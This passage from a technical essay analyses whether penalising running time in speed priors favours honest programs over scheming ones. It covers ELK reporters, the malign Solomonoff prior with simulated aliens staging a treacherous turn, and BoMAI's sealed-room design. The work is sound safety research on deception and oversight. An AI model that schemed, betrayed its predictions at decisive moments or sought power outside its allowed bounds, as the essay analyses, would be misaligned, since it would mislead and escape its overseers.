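A commenter also doubted that a table is always the fastest option. In a circuit, finding one entry among a million takes about 20 layers of gates, while checking whether a number is odd requires reading only its last bit. Hubinger answered that realistic tasks need more computation than a lookup does. The commenter preferred to count physical time, including the time signals spend in wires. This would penalise giant tables, because in three dimensions the distance to the farthest entry grows at least as fast as the cube root of the table's size. Even so, the farthest of a million entries would be only about 100 units away, and a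 program that needs a million steps would still be slower than the lookup.

### A window of prices

Consider three programs that give identical answers in training.

| Program | Length | Running time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,000,000 bits | $2^{10}$ steps | $1{,}000{,}000 + 10\alpha$ |
| Honest | 1,050 bits | $2^{20}$ steps | $1{,}050 + 20\alpha$ |
| Strategic | 1,000 bits | $2^{21}$ steps | $1{,}000 + 21\alpha$ |

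The honest program beats the strategic one when

$$1{,}050 + 20\alpha < 1{,}000 + 21\alpha \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha > 50$$

and it beats the table when

$$1{,}050 + 20\alpha < 1{,}000{,}000 + 10\alpha \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha < 99{,}895$$

So the honest program wins for any $\alpha$ between 50 and 99,895. At Levin's value of 1, the strategic program wins, with 1,021 bits against the honest program's 1,070. At $\alpha = 100{,}000$, the table wins. The upper end of the honest program's range is about 2,000 times the lower end, so someone who knew only the rough size of these programs could aim for the middle.

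Write $\ell$ for a program's length and $\tau$ for the base-2 logarithm of its running time, with subscripts $S$, $H$ and $T$ for the strategic program, the honest program and the table. The window is then

$$\frac{\ell_H - \ell_S}{\tau_S - \tau_H} \;<\; \alpha \;<\; \frac{\ell_T - \ell_H}{\tau_H - \tau_T}$$

The left side is the number of extra bits the honest program needs for each doubling of running time it saves over the strategic program. The right side is the same ratio for the table compared with the honest program.

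### When the window is empty

The example assumes that scheming doubles the running time. If the strategic program is only 0.1% slower than the honest one, the lower limit rises to about 34,700, still well below the upper limit of 99,895. But a smaller set of training cases needs a smaller table, which lowers the upper limit. With a table of 100,000 bits, $\alpha$ must stay below 9,895.

No value of $\alpha$ selects the honest program, because $\alpha$ would have to be above 34,700 for it to beat the strategic program and below 9,895 for it to beat the table. As $\alpha$ rises from zero, the strategic program wins until about 9,899, and the table wins after that. The honest program never wins, although it is faster than the strategic program and about a hundredth of the table's length.

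With the current training data, no value of $\alpha$ selects the honest program, but adding data can change that. The table has to grow to about 348,000 bits before any value of $\alpha$ selects the honest program, which takes roughly three and a half times as many distinct training cases.

The reason is visible on a graph with the logarithm of running time on the horizontal axis, length on the vertical axis, and each program as a point. Programs with the same score lie on a straight line of slope $-\alpha$, and lower lines mean better scores. The winner is the first point that such a line touches as it moves up from below. Changing $\alpha$ tilts the line, but at any tilt it never first touches a point that lies above the straight segment between two others. The programs that win at some $\alpha$ are the corners of the lower convex hull, the shape a string would take if someone pulled it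 tight underneath all the points.

In the first example, the segment from the strategic program to the table passes through 91,818 bits at the honest program's running time. The honest program is only 1,050 bits long, so it lies far below the segment. In the second example, the segment passes through about 1,014 bits, and the honest program lies 36 bits above it, so no price selects it.

The same limit applies to any sum of competing objectives with fixed weights. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls an option "supported" if some set of weights selects it, and notes that a weighted sum can miss the rest when the options are discrete, as programs are. According to theorems in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), positive weights always select an option that can't improve on one objective without getting worse on another. The converse, that each such option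 has weights that select it, requires a convexity condition that a scattered set of programs needn't satisfy. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) says that fixed weights tend to select extremes, and the two extremes here are the strategic program and the table.

### Changing the formula instead of the price

The second window is empty only for rules that use the logarithm of running time. A linear penalty of $\lambda$ bits per step gives a different graph, with ordinary running time on the horizontal axis. The strategic program takes about 1,049 more steps than the honest one, and the honest program takes about 1,047,600 more than the table. The honest program therefore wins when

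$$\frac{50}{1{,}049} < \lambda < \frac{98{,}950}{1{,}047{,}600}$$

or roughly between 0.048 and 0.094 bits per step.

A linear penalty never does worse in this respect. The logarithm curve lies below its tangent at the honest program's running time $t_H$, so for any rival with running time $t$,

$$\log_2 t \le \log_2 t_H + \frac{t - t_H}{t_H \ln 2}$$

If the honest program is selected at some $\alpha$, it is also selected under a linear penalty with $\lambda = \alpha / (t_H \ln 2)$, as substituting this bound into the scores shows. The converse can fail, as it does here.

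A hard time limit goes further, because it can select any program as long as no other is both as short and as fast. In the second example, a limit anywhere from 1,048,576 to 1,049,624 steps excludes the strategic program and leaves the honest one as the shortest within the limit. But the developer would have to know the honest program's running time to within 0.1%. The linear penalty allows more error, though $\lambda$ still has to be right to within a factor of two.

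### A reporter that translates or imitates

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the most detailed treatment of the hope that penalizing computation could select honest answers, though its problem doesn't involve scheming. It describes an AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show if the AI takes certain actions. A thief might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predictor could represent this correctly while predicting footage that looks fine. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening.

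People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer, and two very different reporters do equally well on those cases. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal model of the situation into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. If the tampering is good enough to fool a person, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

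Rewarding correct answers can't reliably separate the two. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect training feedback. Their theorem covers any training method that doesn't favour one agent over another when both perform optimally under every change in conditions. A penalty on computation can favour one such agent over another, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, but it doesn't show that the penalty works either.

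Christiano and colleagues first consider a penalty on length. This penalty fails if the predictor is complicated enough, because the translator has to describe how each human concept appears in the predictor's workings, and they see no obvious upper bound on the length of that description. The human simulator needs only a model of human reasoning, whose length does not grow with the predictor.

They find a penalty on computation more promising. The simulator has to work through a person's whole model of the world to answer one question, while the translator can look up something the predictor has already computed. The translator could lose this advantage if the predictor tracks $10^{13}$ separate facts, because even a simple question may then require looking at a great many of them. But the simulator's inference is never really finished, since many problems in the world are too hard to solve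 exactly, and the translator can reuse the predictor's progress on them. That benefit might grow as the predictor improves.

The argument then depends on how hard the training questions are. If people's reasoning about them is easy to reproduce, the simulator's running time stays fixed while the translator's grows with the predictor. Very hard questions may not help, because neither reporter can answer some of them. For example, the predictor can't read an encrypted message any better than a person can. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the training data would need hard enough problems, and that translation would also have to be a "cost-effective way to improve speed", meaning that no other change to the simulator saves more time. They couldn't rule out that a clever dataset would achieve this, and left the question for further research.

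### Why being faster isn't enough

Hubinger thinks the argument fails at the cost-effectiveness condition. Penalizing computation alone leads to a lookup table, so the rule must also penalize length substantially. The translator's extra length may then outweigh all the time it saves.

The three-program example shows how demanding this condition is. Let the human simulator take the place of the strategic program, and the translator that of the honest one. The translator then wins for $\alpha$ between 50 and 99,895. Now suppose that 20 bits of shortcuts would cut the simulator's running time from $2^{21}$ steps to $2^{20.2}$, a saving of about 43%. Compared with this improved simulator, the translator spends 30 more bits to save a fifth of a doubling, so it wins only if $\alpha$ exceeds

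$$\frac{1{,}050 - 1{,}020}{20.2 - 20} = 150$$

If the same 20 bits reduced the simulator's running time to $2^{20}$ steps, the translator would be longer and no faster, so it would lose at every price. Adding another rival program to the comparison can shrink the window but cannot widen it.

The translator could also be much longer than 1,050 bits, and in this example it can be selected at some $\alpha$ only if it is shorter than 91,818 bits. Hubinger concludes that penalties on computation don't fully solve the problem in the worst case, where the translator can be arbitrarily more complex than the simulator. The same objection applies to scheming, since an honest model has to save enough running time to offset its extra length.

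Christiano and colleagues would be happy with a partial solution, in which the best reporter contains a direct translator as a useful part, even if the reporter sometimes gives other answers. This is because they think the hardest step is finding any task for which translation is the best method.

They also consider making the simulator slower instead of raising $\alpha$. Training could compare a reporter's answers across many situations and penalise inconsistencies, so that a simulator would have to give consistent answers in all of them. If this raised the simulator's running time from $2^{21}$ steps to $2^{30}$, the lower limit on $\alpha$ would fall from 50 to 5. However, they suspect that a reporter could find a way to look consistent, and that the work this takes might not grow with the complexity of the predictor.

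*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on an early 2022 contest that drew 197 proposals for this problem, answered many of them with cases where the human simulator is both simpler and faster than the translator. In those cases, no penalty on running time can help select the translator, whether it is logarithmic, linear or a hard limit. An appendix to the 2021 report describes how this could happen in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The translator has to store the full pattern of cells that makes up each object and check every cell in it. A human simulator tracks whole objects, so as the patterns get larger, it can become both shorter and faster than the translator.

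### A search that resets the price

A higher $\alpha$ also can't fix a problem that arises because a trained model may itself search for an algorithm to do the task. Hubinger argues that looking for the fastest algorithm isn't the fastest way to search. A quick search finds whatever is easiest to reach, which is likely to be short. A higher $\alpha$ therefore favours a model that searches quickly, and such a model tends to settle on a short, possibly deceptive program.

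For a blind search, the effect follows from Levin's own arithmetic. Finding a program $p$ takes about $2^{|p|} \times t(p)$ steps, so the penalty on the search is

$$\alpha \log_2\!\left(2^{|p|} \times t(p)\right) = \alpha\,\bigl(|p| + \log_2 t(p)\bigr)$$

The expression in brackets is the Kt-cost of $p$. Levin's rate therefore applies to the program inside the searcher, whatever $\alpha$ applies to the searcher itself. In the first example, the penalty is $1{,}021\alpha$ for a search that ends at the strategic program and $1{,}070\alpha$ for one that ends at the honest program, so raising $\alpha$ now increases the strategic program's advantage.

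No model could find a 1,000-bit program by blind search, and a well-guided search could favour something else. The reply in Hubinger's dialogue is that speed may not be special here, since the simplest search procedure needn't look for the simplest program either.

### Rates that nobody has to tune

Even if some exchange rates select the honest program, someone still has to find one. Hubinger notes that many arguments for penalising computation begin with "there exists a speed prior such that", which is of little use without a way to identify the right prior. The post that named the exchange rate doesn't provide a way to find it either. In their sample code for the reporter, Christiano and colleagues multiply elapsed time by 0.1 and add the result to the training loss. They give no reason for choosing 0.1, and they use it for every other penalty they try. With the same coefficient, measuring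 time in milliseconds instead of seconds would make the penalty a thousand times larger.

Hubinger sees circuit size, counted here in logic gates, as the best solution. A circuit has no loops, so a calculation that repeats a thousand times needs a thousand copies of its gates. The number of gates therefore measures both how much there is to describe and how much work the circuit does. This definition fixes the balance between length and time, so there is no coefficient to set.

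Circuit size has a built-in exchange rate between program length and running time, but that rate can still be wrong. Circuit size is roughly one gate for each stored bit plus one for each step, which is a linear penalty with $\lambda = 1$. In the first example, the strategic program then needs 2,098,152 gates, the honest program 1,049,626, and the table 1,001,024, so the table is selected. With 5% more training cases, the table would be 5% longer and the honest program would be selected instead. Circuit size reliably rejects the strategic program here because scheming doubles the work, but whether it selects the honest program or the table depends on the amount of training data.

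Hubinger concedes that nobody has a clear reason to think circuit size strikes the right balance for honest reporting or for deception, but also knows of no strong reason why it wouldn't. One commenter on the post thought the comparison with programs was misleading. In the commenter's view, the relevant measure for a neural network is how likely a function is under the random weights that training starts from, which needn't follow either length or speed. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still listed the underlying question as an open project in its 2025 guide for applicants, inviting researchers to find out whether ideas about scheming and the speed prior have any counterpart in more realistic descriptions of how networks train.

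## Strategic programs that simulate whole worlds

The strategic programs compared so far do an honest program's task plus some extra reasoning. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, has described another kind, which simulates a whole universe whose inhabitants do the strategic reasoning. Simulating a universe makes the program shorter than any practical predictor but too slow for any computer to run.

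### Predictors with their own reasons

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates Christiano's argument with programs that could predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person and their surroundings. Another simulates our universe from the beginning and reads off the typing. It may be shorter than the first, since the early universe takes fewer bits to describe than the Earth does. A third simulates a different universe, in which somebody has built a simulation of ours, and prints what that simulation shows.

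The people in that other universe might build such a simulation to gain influence. If their physics is simple, they can work out that short programs simulate their world and that Solomonoff's rule gives those programs a lot of weight. Anyone who uses the rule to make decisions then relies partly on them. They predict correctly until an important decision comes up, and then shift the prediction towards the outcome they want. The program contains only some laws of physics, a starting state and a rule for where to read the output, so nobody has to write this strategy into the code.

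The post estimates the program's length from Conway's Game of Life. The game's rules take as little as 6 bytes in one programming language. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might fit in 8 bytes, though that figure is a guess, and a rule for reading one cell at intervals might take 2. Allowing for error, the post estimates that a program for a world with goal-directed inhabitants would take 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits.

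The inhabitants can also concentrate on predicting a small fraction of universes and decisions well. The post's guess is that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours their world, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Focusing on those cases multiplies the weight of their predictions there by $10^9$ to $10^{12}$, a gain of 30 to 40 bits.

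### The charge for a universe

Solomonoff's rule adds no penalty for all this computation. To work out how much Levin's rule would penalize it, we need to know how many steps a universe takes. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, starts from a theorem that limits how many elementary operations a physical system can perform per second, given its energy. Over the history of the universe, the total is about $(t/t_P)^2$, or about $10^{120}$ operations, where $t$ is the age of the universe and $t_P$ is the Planck time, about $5.4 \times 10^{-44}$ seconds. All the matter in the universe can have performed at most this many operations, and a quantum computer would need at least this many to simulate the universe.

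At one step per operation, Levin's measure charges

$$\log_2 10^{120} = 120 \times 3.32 \approx 399 \text{ bits}$$

Lloyd ignores factors of about ten, but each of them would change the charge by only 3.3 bits.

Simulating the entire history of a universe therefore adds as much to a program's Kt-cost as 50 characters of text. An 8,000-bit program that simulates a world has a Kt-cost of 8,399 bits. A trillion-bit neural network that made the same predictions would have a Kt-cost almost a trillion bits higher. Even if the network needed only 10,000 steps, the time coefficient $\alpha$ would have to exceed 2.6 billion for the network to have the lower Kt-cost.

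Levin's rate also does little to favor a plain simulation of our universe over a simulation of one full of schemers. If the schemers' universe takes a trillion times as many steps, its score is 40 bits worse, which is no more than the upper estimate of what the schemers gain by choosing their targets.

Levin's rate does remove one shortcut that Solomonoff's rule allows. Some enormous numbers have short descriptions, so under Solomonoff's rule a program can wait for an enormous number of steps with almost no added length. At Levin's rate, counting to $N$ adds at least $\log_2 N$ bits, because it takes at least $N$ steps. This is about as many bits as it takes to write out a typical number of that size. Waiting for $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ steps adds about 3.3 million bits.

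### Quantum physics on a classical machine

The figure of 399 bits assumes that the reference machine is a quantum computer, but the usual one is classical. The direct way for a classical machine to simulate $n$ quantum bits exactly is to track $2^n$ numbers, one for each combination of bit values. Lloyd estimates that the matter in the universe can register about $10^{90}$ bits, so the simulation would take at least $2^{10^{90}}$ steps, and the running-time term would be about $10^{90}$ bits. A faster method would reduce this term. If the slowdown were only quadratic, for example, it would be 797 bits.

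The larger penalty for running time falls mainly on the honest hypothesis, because a simulated world doesn't need quantum physics. The Game of Life runs easily on a classical machine, and its inhabitants can look for fast approximations to our physics instead of simulating it exactly.

As an invented example, suppose our physics takes 1,000 bits to write down, a fast approximation takes 100,000 bits, and the inhabitants' world takes 8,000 bits and $10^{120}$ steps, including the work of predicting us. These totals leave out any bits needed to locate our data.

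| Program | Length | Kt-cost on a quantum machine | Kt-cost on a classical machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulation of our physics | 1,000 bits | 1,399 bits | About $10^{90}$ bits |
| Game of Life world whose inhabitants predict us | 8,000 bits | 8,399 bits | 8,399 bits |
| Stored approximation that takes $2^{40}$ steps | 100,000 bits | 100,040 bits | 100,040 bits |

The result here depends on the choice of machine. The honest simulation wins by 7,000 bits on the quantum machine, but the inhabitants win on the classical one.

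### A penalty on steps per episode

A fixed penalty per step counts much more heavily against such programs. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, use one in the design of an AI agent called BoMAI. The agent works in a sealed room with a human operator who types in its rewards. It maximises only the reward for the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode, so nothing it causes outside can raise that reward.

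BoMAI has to learn this from experience, though. It plans with whichever world-model (a program that predicts observations and rewards) is currently the most probable. In one candidate, the reward is whatever the operator types, and in another it is whatever the computer's memory holds a year later. Both predict the same rewards as long as nobody tampers with the memory, but an agent that plans with the second has a reason to seek power outside the room and change its contents. The data fit both equally well, so the choice depends on the prior.

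Each world-model is a Turing machine with $S$ internal states and an allowance of $\ell$ steps per episode. Its prior probability is proportional to

$$S^{-2-\varepsilon}\,(c_1 S)^{-c_2 S}\,\beta^{\ell}$$

Here $(c_1 S)^{c_2 S}$ is the number of machines with $S$ states, $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. The first two factors penalise size and correspond to program length. The last factor penalises running time linearly, by $\lambda = \log_2(1/\beta)$ bits per step, so a smaller $\beta$ gives a larger penalty. The penalty is one bit per step when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 0.15 bits when $\beta$ is 0.9.

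Lloyd's figures imply that an hour of the universe's history takes roughly $10^{106}$ operations. With $\beta = 0.9$ and hour-long episodes, a model that simulated the universe would start more than $10^{105}$ bits behind. At Levin's rate, an extra hour adds about $10^{-14}$ bits to the complexity of a simulation that has already run for $10^{120}$ steps.

However, each machine also gets $n$ extra steps over its lifetime that don't count toward the penalty, so a program can do a long calculation once without lowering its prior.

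Cohen and colleagues prove that if $n$ is large enough and $\beta$ small enough, then with probability 1 BoMAI eventually uses only "benign" world-models, in which the reward doesn't depend on anything the agent causes outside the room. The result rests on four assumptions:

- The models that BoMAI considers include the true environment and the policy of the human who sometimes chooses its actions.
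- A model that reads the memory later wastes time. A random draw decides whether the operator takes an amnesia drug before leaving. To simulate the following year, the model has to guess the outcome, and each wrong guess costs at least a fixed number of steps compared with the fastest honest model.
- A model that applies different rules to different actions or times has a lower prior than one that applies a single one of those rules throughout.
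- The only short description of an accurate model is that it simulates some feature of the real world.

They call the last three "very plausible but not ironclad".

Suppose the memory-reading model is $k$ bits shorter than the honest one but takes $\delta$ more steps per episode. It loses when

$$\delta \log_2(1/\beta) > k$$

The saving $k$ can't exceed the length of the honest model, so a single $\beta$ can work against every such rival, though it may have to be extremely small. If the honest model is a million bits long and $\delta$ is 1,000 steps, guaranteed safety requires a penalty of 1,000 bits per step, or $\beta = 2^{-1000}$. BoMAI would then need a billion bits of evidence before it accepted a model that takes a million more steps per episode.

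Cohen invited criticism of an earlier version in a 2019 forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. Wei Dai commented that if $\beta$ is too small, the favoured model just prints random bits. Cohen suggested starting with $\beta$ too small and raising it slowly, since the agent would at first be useless but not dangerous. Dai replied that this still requires knowing where the safe range ends.

### Science with and without a treacherous turn

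Dai also raised the problem of simulated aliens. Cohen had thought that simulating quantum physics on a classical machine might cause only a quadratic slowdown, but Dai pointed to sources that give an exponential one. An exact simulation of physics then has a tiny prior unless $\beta$ is extremely close to 1. But if $\beta$ is that close to 1, programs that simulate aliens are hardly penalized for slowness either, and "everything comes down to program length".

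Cohen first answered that the aliens must use some algorithm to predict us. A program that simulates the aliens, runs their algorithm and eventually betrays us is slower than the algorithm alone, so it scores worse. Dai replied that the simulating program could still be shorter, because specifying aliens with a reason to invent the algorithm might take fewer bits than writing out the algorithm.

Christiano supposes that physics takes $n$ bits to specify and that a reasonable fast approximation takes $N$, which is far larger. A program that stores the approximation must contain all $N$ bits, but a reasoner can derive it from the $n$ bits of physics. In the table above, $N$ is 100,000, compared with 8,399 for the inhabitants, who reach the same predictions.

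Cohen replied that a program with no hidden goal can make the same saving. The speed prior also contains a program that only does science, and Cohen argued that it has a shorter description than one that does science and then turns treacherous. Christiano had already granted that "do science" takes only slightly more than $n$ bits. But he expected the program that did it best to be a goal-directed reasoner, which brings back the original worry.

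*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives a further reason to doubt Cohen's reply. Adding a treacherous turn to a finished predictor makes it longer, but simulated people turn treacherous because of what they want, so their treachery needs no extra code. Cohen's comparison therefore works for two hand-written scientists, but not for a hand-written scientist and a world in which scientists evolve. At Levin's rate, the hand-written scientist can save at most 399 bits of running time in this example, so it wins only if writing it directly takes no more than about 50 extra characters.

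One of Cohen's suggestions was a program that searches for the best approximation to physics within a small number of steps. Its description is barely longer than that of physics. Christiano objected that a brute-force search would have almost no weight under a speed prior. At Levin's rate, blind search again does about as well as storing the answer. Christiano then asked for a search method that no goal-directed reasoner would match on both length and speed. Cohen thought a powerful heuristic search might qualify, but had no concrete algorithm in mind.

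Christiano concluded that the only good arguments for a time penalty apply in the limit where only running time matters, because the penalty then rules out all reasoning. He added that the threshold depends on the physics, because physics that takes more computation needs a larger penalty.

A simple calculation shows how such a threshold arises. If deriving the approximation takes $R$ steps in every episode, storing it is better when

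$$\lambda R > N - n$$

In the example, $N - n$ is 99,000 bits. With $\beta = 0.9$, the penalty rules out the reasoner only if $R$ is above about 650,000 steps. An alien civilisation would need vastly more steps, but a compact, directly coded reasoner might not. Christiano similarly thought that penalising computation probably excludes "crazy alien civilizations" but not simpler scientists. If physics is harder to approximate, $N - n$ grows, and so does the penalty needed to rule out the reasoner. If the reasoner derives the approximation once, within its $n$ unpenalised steps, this penalty disappears at every $\beta$.

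### A computer inside a simulated world

Cohen also expected the aliens to lose time because they would run their predictor on a computer inside their own world, and was 97% confident that this would slow the predictor by at least a factor of two. Doubling the running time is equivalent to adding one bit of program length at Levin's rate, but 152,000 bits with $\beta = 0.9$ and a predictor that takes a million steps per episode.

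Christiano thought the aliens might avoid even this if the code for their physics contained a bug they could exploit to run their own code directly on the reference machine at full speed. Dai pointed out that some machines don't allow this. The programming language C, for instance, has no built-in way to turn text into a program that runs as fast as the original code. Christiano agreed. He considered the ability desirable in a machine that defines a speed prior, but was willing to give it up for safety.

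Cohen later replaced the prior. The safety argument in the 2020 version depends on how much memory world-models need. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) still makes only informal claims about what happens before the agent becomes safe.

### Time limits and our own universe

The inhabitants of a simulated world would need to use their own computing resources to influence other universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers the objection that they would rather use those resources for something else. It answers that the amount of computation needed is relatively fixed, while the number of universes they could influence is large, and that this computation may be easy in worlds with abundant computing power. The need for this computation could deter them from trying, which would protect us even under a rule that ignores running time.

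In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one reader proposes a hard limit on both program length and running time. The resulting predictor's total error is still bounded relative to any efficient program within the limits. Another reader objects that a time limit will usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because its physics takes so much computation. The search would then settle on some faster predictor, which might have goals of its own. The first reader would accept any fast predictor that works, since scientists also rely on approximations. The second replies that a bound on total error can't rule out a predictor that is almost always right and saves its deliberate mistakes for when they help it most.

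## What theory fixes about the price and what it leaves to choice

Every exchange rate so far is based on step counts on a reference machine. Levin's definition doesn't specify which machine, and that is enough by itself to argue that the rate is arbitrary.

### Which machine counts the steps

Any universal machine can run programs written for another by using an interpreter. The interpreter adds the same number of bits to every program's length, so a program that was 50 bits shorter than another stays 50 bits shorter.

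Running times are less stable across machine models. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, give the example of recognizing palindromes. A Turing machine with several tapes can check a word of length $n$ in time proportional to $n$, while a single-tape machine needs time proportional to $n^2$. In general, a single-tape machine can simulate $t$ steps of a multi-tape machine in about $t^2$ steps, and a multi-tape machine can simulate $t$ steps of a random-access machine, a model close to a real computer, in about $t^3$ steps.

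Raising a running time to a power multiplies its logarithm:

$$|p| + \log_2 t^{c} = |p| + c \log_2 t$$

A time coefficient of 1 on the slower machine is therefore a coefficient of $c$ on the faster one. If every program slows down by the full amount, shortening a program by fifty bits offsets the following slowdowns, measured on the faster machine.

| Steps on the slower machine | Time coefficient $\alpha$ on the faster machine | Slowdown that 50 bits buy |
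|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 1 | $2^{50}$, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ times |
| $t^2$ (multi-tape to one-tape) | 2 | $2^{25}$, about 34 million times |
| $t^3$ (random-access to multi-tape) | 3 | about 104,000 times |
| $t^6$ (random-access to one-tape) | 6 | about 320 times |

If anything, the argument overstates how well a difference in program length survives a change of machine. An interpreter adds the same number of bits to both programs, but the shortest program on a new machine doesn't have to use the interpreter. If the machine has a single instruction for the honest goal, only the honest program gets shorter, and the other program's 50-bit lead may disappear.

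The powers, however, are upper limits, and a change of machine can slow one program more than another. The strategic program takes 10,000 steps and the honest one 9,990, so the logarithms of their running times differ by 0.0014 bits. If the new machine squares both times, the difference grows to 0.0029 bits. If it squares only the strategic program's time, the difference is 13.3 bits, and if it raises only that time to the fifth power, the difference is 53 bits and the honest program wins. If the machine raised both times to the same power, that power would have to be about 34,600 for the honest program to win.

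No practical machine is that slow, but the usual standard, the extended Church-Turing thesis, doesn't exclude one. It holds that all "reasonable" machines can simulate one another with at most polynomial overhead, and $t^{34{,}600}$ is a polynomial. Ladha and colleagues point out that the literature often leaves "reasonable" vague.

A stricter standard limits the rate much more tightly. Lu and Oliveira use a "time-optimal" universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine with a constant number of extra bits and a slowdown from $t$ steps to about $t \log t$. Apart from constants, this adds at most 3.7 bits to the score of a 10,000-step program and 5.3 bits to that of a trillion-step one. Because the slowdown adds nearly the same amount to the honest program's score, the ten extra steps make a difference of only 0.0016 bits. The rate is therefore nearly fixed for anyone who accepts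 only time-optimal Turing machines, though random-access machines fall outside that class.

The weight on length can also depend on the machine. Solomonoff's weight of $2^{-|p|}$ followed from letting any string of bits pad out a short program. Imafuku (2025), in *Algorithmic Temperature Induced by Adopted Regular Universal Turing Machine*, considers machines that allow only certain kinds of padding. If the number of allowed paddings grows by a factor of $\mu$ with each extra symbol, a program whose essential part has $L$ bits gets a weight of $\mu^{-L}$. Unrestricted binary padding gives $\mu = 2$, which is Solomonoff's rule. With $\mu = \sqrt{2}$, a 50-bit saving gives odds of only $2^{25}$. If the weights are then divided by running time, the shorter program breaks even when it runs $2^{25}$ times as long, the same ratio as under Solomonoff's rule with every running time squared.

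### Which weights add up

Baez and Stay (2010), in *Algorithmic Thermodynamics*, treat the exchange rate as adjustable. They compare a collection of programs to a gas, with the logarithm of running time as its energy and program length as its volume. The trade-off between the two corresponds to the gas's pressure. They call Kolmogorov complexity and Levin complexity "just two examples from a continuum of options".

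To see which options work as priors, give length and time a coefficient each, so that a program's weight is

$$2^{-a|p|}\; t^{-b}$$

The ranking of programs depends only on the ratio $\alpha = b/a$. Levin's rate has $a = b = 1$, and Schmidhuber's speed prior has $a = 2$ and $b = 1$.

For self-delimiting programs, Baez and Stay show that the weights have a finite total whenever $a$ is at least 1 and $b$ is at least 0. When $b = 0$, so that running time does not affect the weights, the total is infinite for any $a$ below 1. At $a = 1$ it is finite but, like Solomonoff's prior, cannot be computed exactly. Any $b$ above 0 makes it computable, because the programs that need more than $t$ steps together contribute at most $t^{-b}$.

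A computable prior therefore has to penalize running time, but in principle a hundredth of Levin's penalty is enough. A penalty that small would be hopeless in practice, because ensuring that the unfinished programs contribute less than 0.001 would require running each program for $10^{300}$ steps at $b = 0.01$, compared with 1,000 steps at $b = 1$.

### A bound on prediction error

A computable prior can still predict badly. Filan and colleagues proved the first guarantee of good prediction for a speed prior. Their guarantee is for $S_{Kt}$, the prior that matches Levin's rate.

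Suppose the data come from a probability distribution $\mu$, and each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Let $L_\mu$ be the expected total loss, over $n$ symbols, of a predictor that knows $\mu$, and let $L_S$ be the expected loss of one that uses $S_{Kt}$. If a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate $\mu$ to within a constant factor, then

$$L_S - L_\mu \le 2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_\mu D_n}, \qquad D_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{\mu(x)}{S_{Kt}(x)}\right] = O(\log n)$$

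The relative entropy $D_n$ measures how much less probability $S_{Kt}$ gives the data than $\mu$ does, on average and on a logarithmic scale. The theorem bounds it by a constant times $\log n$.

Suppose $D_n$ is $5 \ln n$, which is about 69 after a million symbols. If the data follow a fixed rule, the informed predictor makes no errors and $S_{Kt}$ makes at most 138. If randomness causes the informed predictor to make 100,000 errors, $S_{Kt}$ makes at most about 5,400 more than that.

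The proof builds a machine that decodes short programs into data from $\mu$. The machine divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces, one for each string of $n$ symbols, each as wide as its string's probability. A program's bits, read as the first digits of a binary fraction, pick out a smaller interval, and the machine prints the string whose piece contains it. Every piece contains such an interval at least a quarter as wide as the piece, so some program for $x$ has at most $\log_2(1/\mu(x)) + 2$ bits. For a particular series of 1,000 fair coin tosses, the bound is 1,002 bits.

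The decoder calculates two probabilities for each symbol, and each calculation takes polynomial time. The reference machine then has to imitate the decoder, which takes a fixed number of extra bits and raises the running time to at most some fixed power. The total time is still polynomial in $n$, so for some constant $c$ and some polynomial $g$,

$$S_{Kt}(x) \ge \frac{c\,\mu(x)}{g(n)}$$

Taking logarithms gives $D_n \le \ln g(n) + \text{constant}$, which is $O(\log n)$.

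This argument also works with time coefficients other than 1. If the weight is $2^{-|p|}\,t^{-b}$, the polynomial becomes $g(n)^b$ and its logarithm is $b$ times as large, which is still $O(\log n)$ for any fixed $b$. The guarantee also holds if the reference machine changes, because the proof already allows for a power of the running time. It therefore holds under every change of rate in the table of machines.

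A high rate delays when the guarantee becomes useful. In the illustration, the limit on errors for rule-governed data is $10\,b \ln n$. This falls below one error per symbol after 36 symbols when $b = 1$, but only after 5.4 million symbols when $b = 34{,}600$, the value at which the honest program beats the strategic one.

The theorem also does not constrain which of those two programs gets the weight. They make the same predictions throughout training, so the loss is the same whichever one the prior favours.

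### Charging twice for length

Schmidhuber's speed prior gives each program a weight of about $2^{-2|p|}/t$. Putting the decoder's program into this formula gives a lower bound of $\mu(x)^2$ divided by a polynomial, instead of $\mu(x)$. The limit on the relative entropy becomes

$$D_n \le O(\log n) + H$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the data, a measure of how much randomness they contain.

For data that follow a fixed rule, $\mu(x) = 1$, so squaring it changes nothing, and Filan and colleagues prove that Schmidhuber's prior also makes only $O(\log n)$ errors. For coin tosses, $H$ grows by one bit per toss. A program that prints 1,000 particular tosses must contain them, so it is about 1,000 bits long. Its weight of $2^{-1000}$ under the ordinary rule matches the true probability of those tosses, but counting the length twice reduces the weight to $2^{-2000}$. This shortfall grows with every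 toss, so the limit on total loss grows in proportion to the data and guarantees nothing useful.

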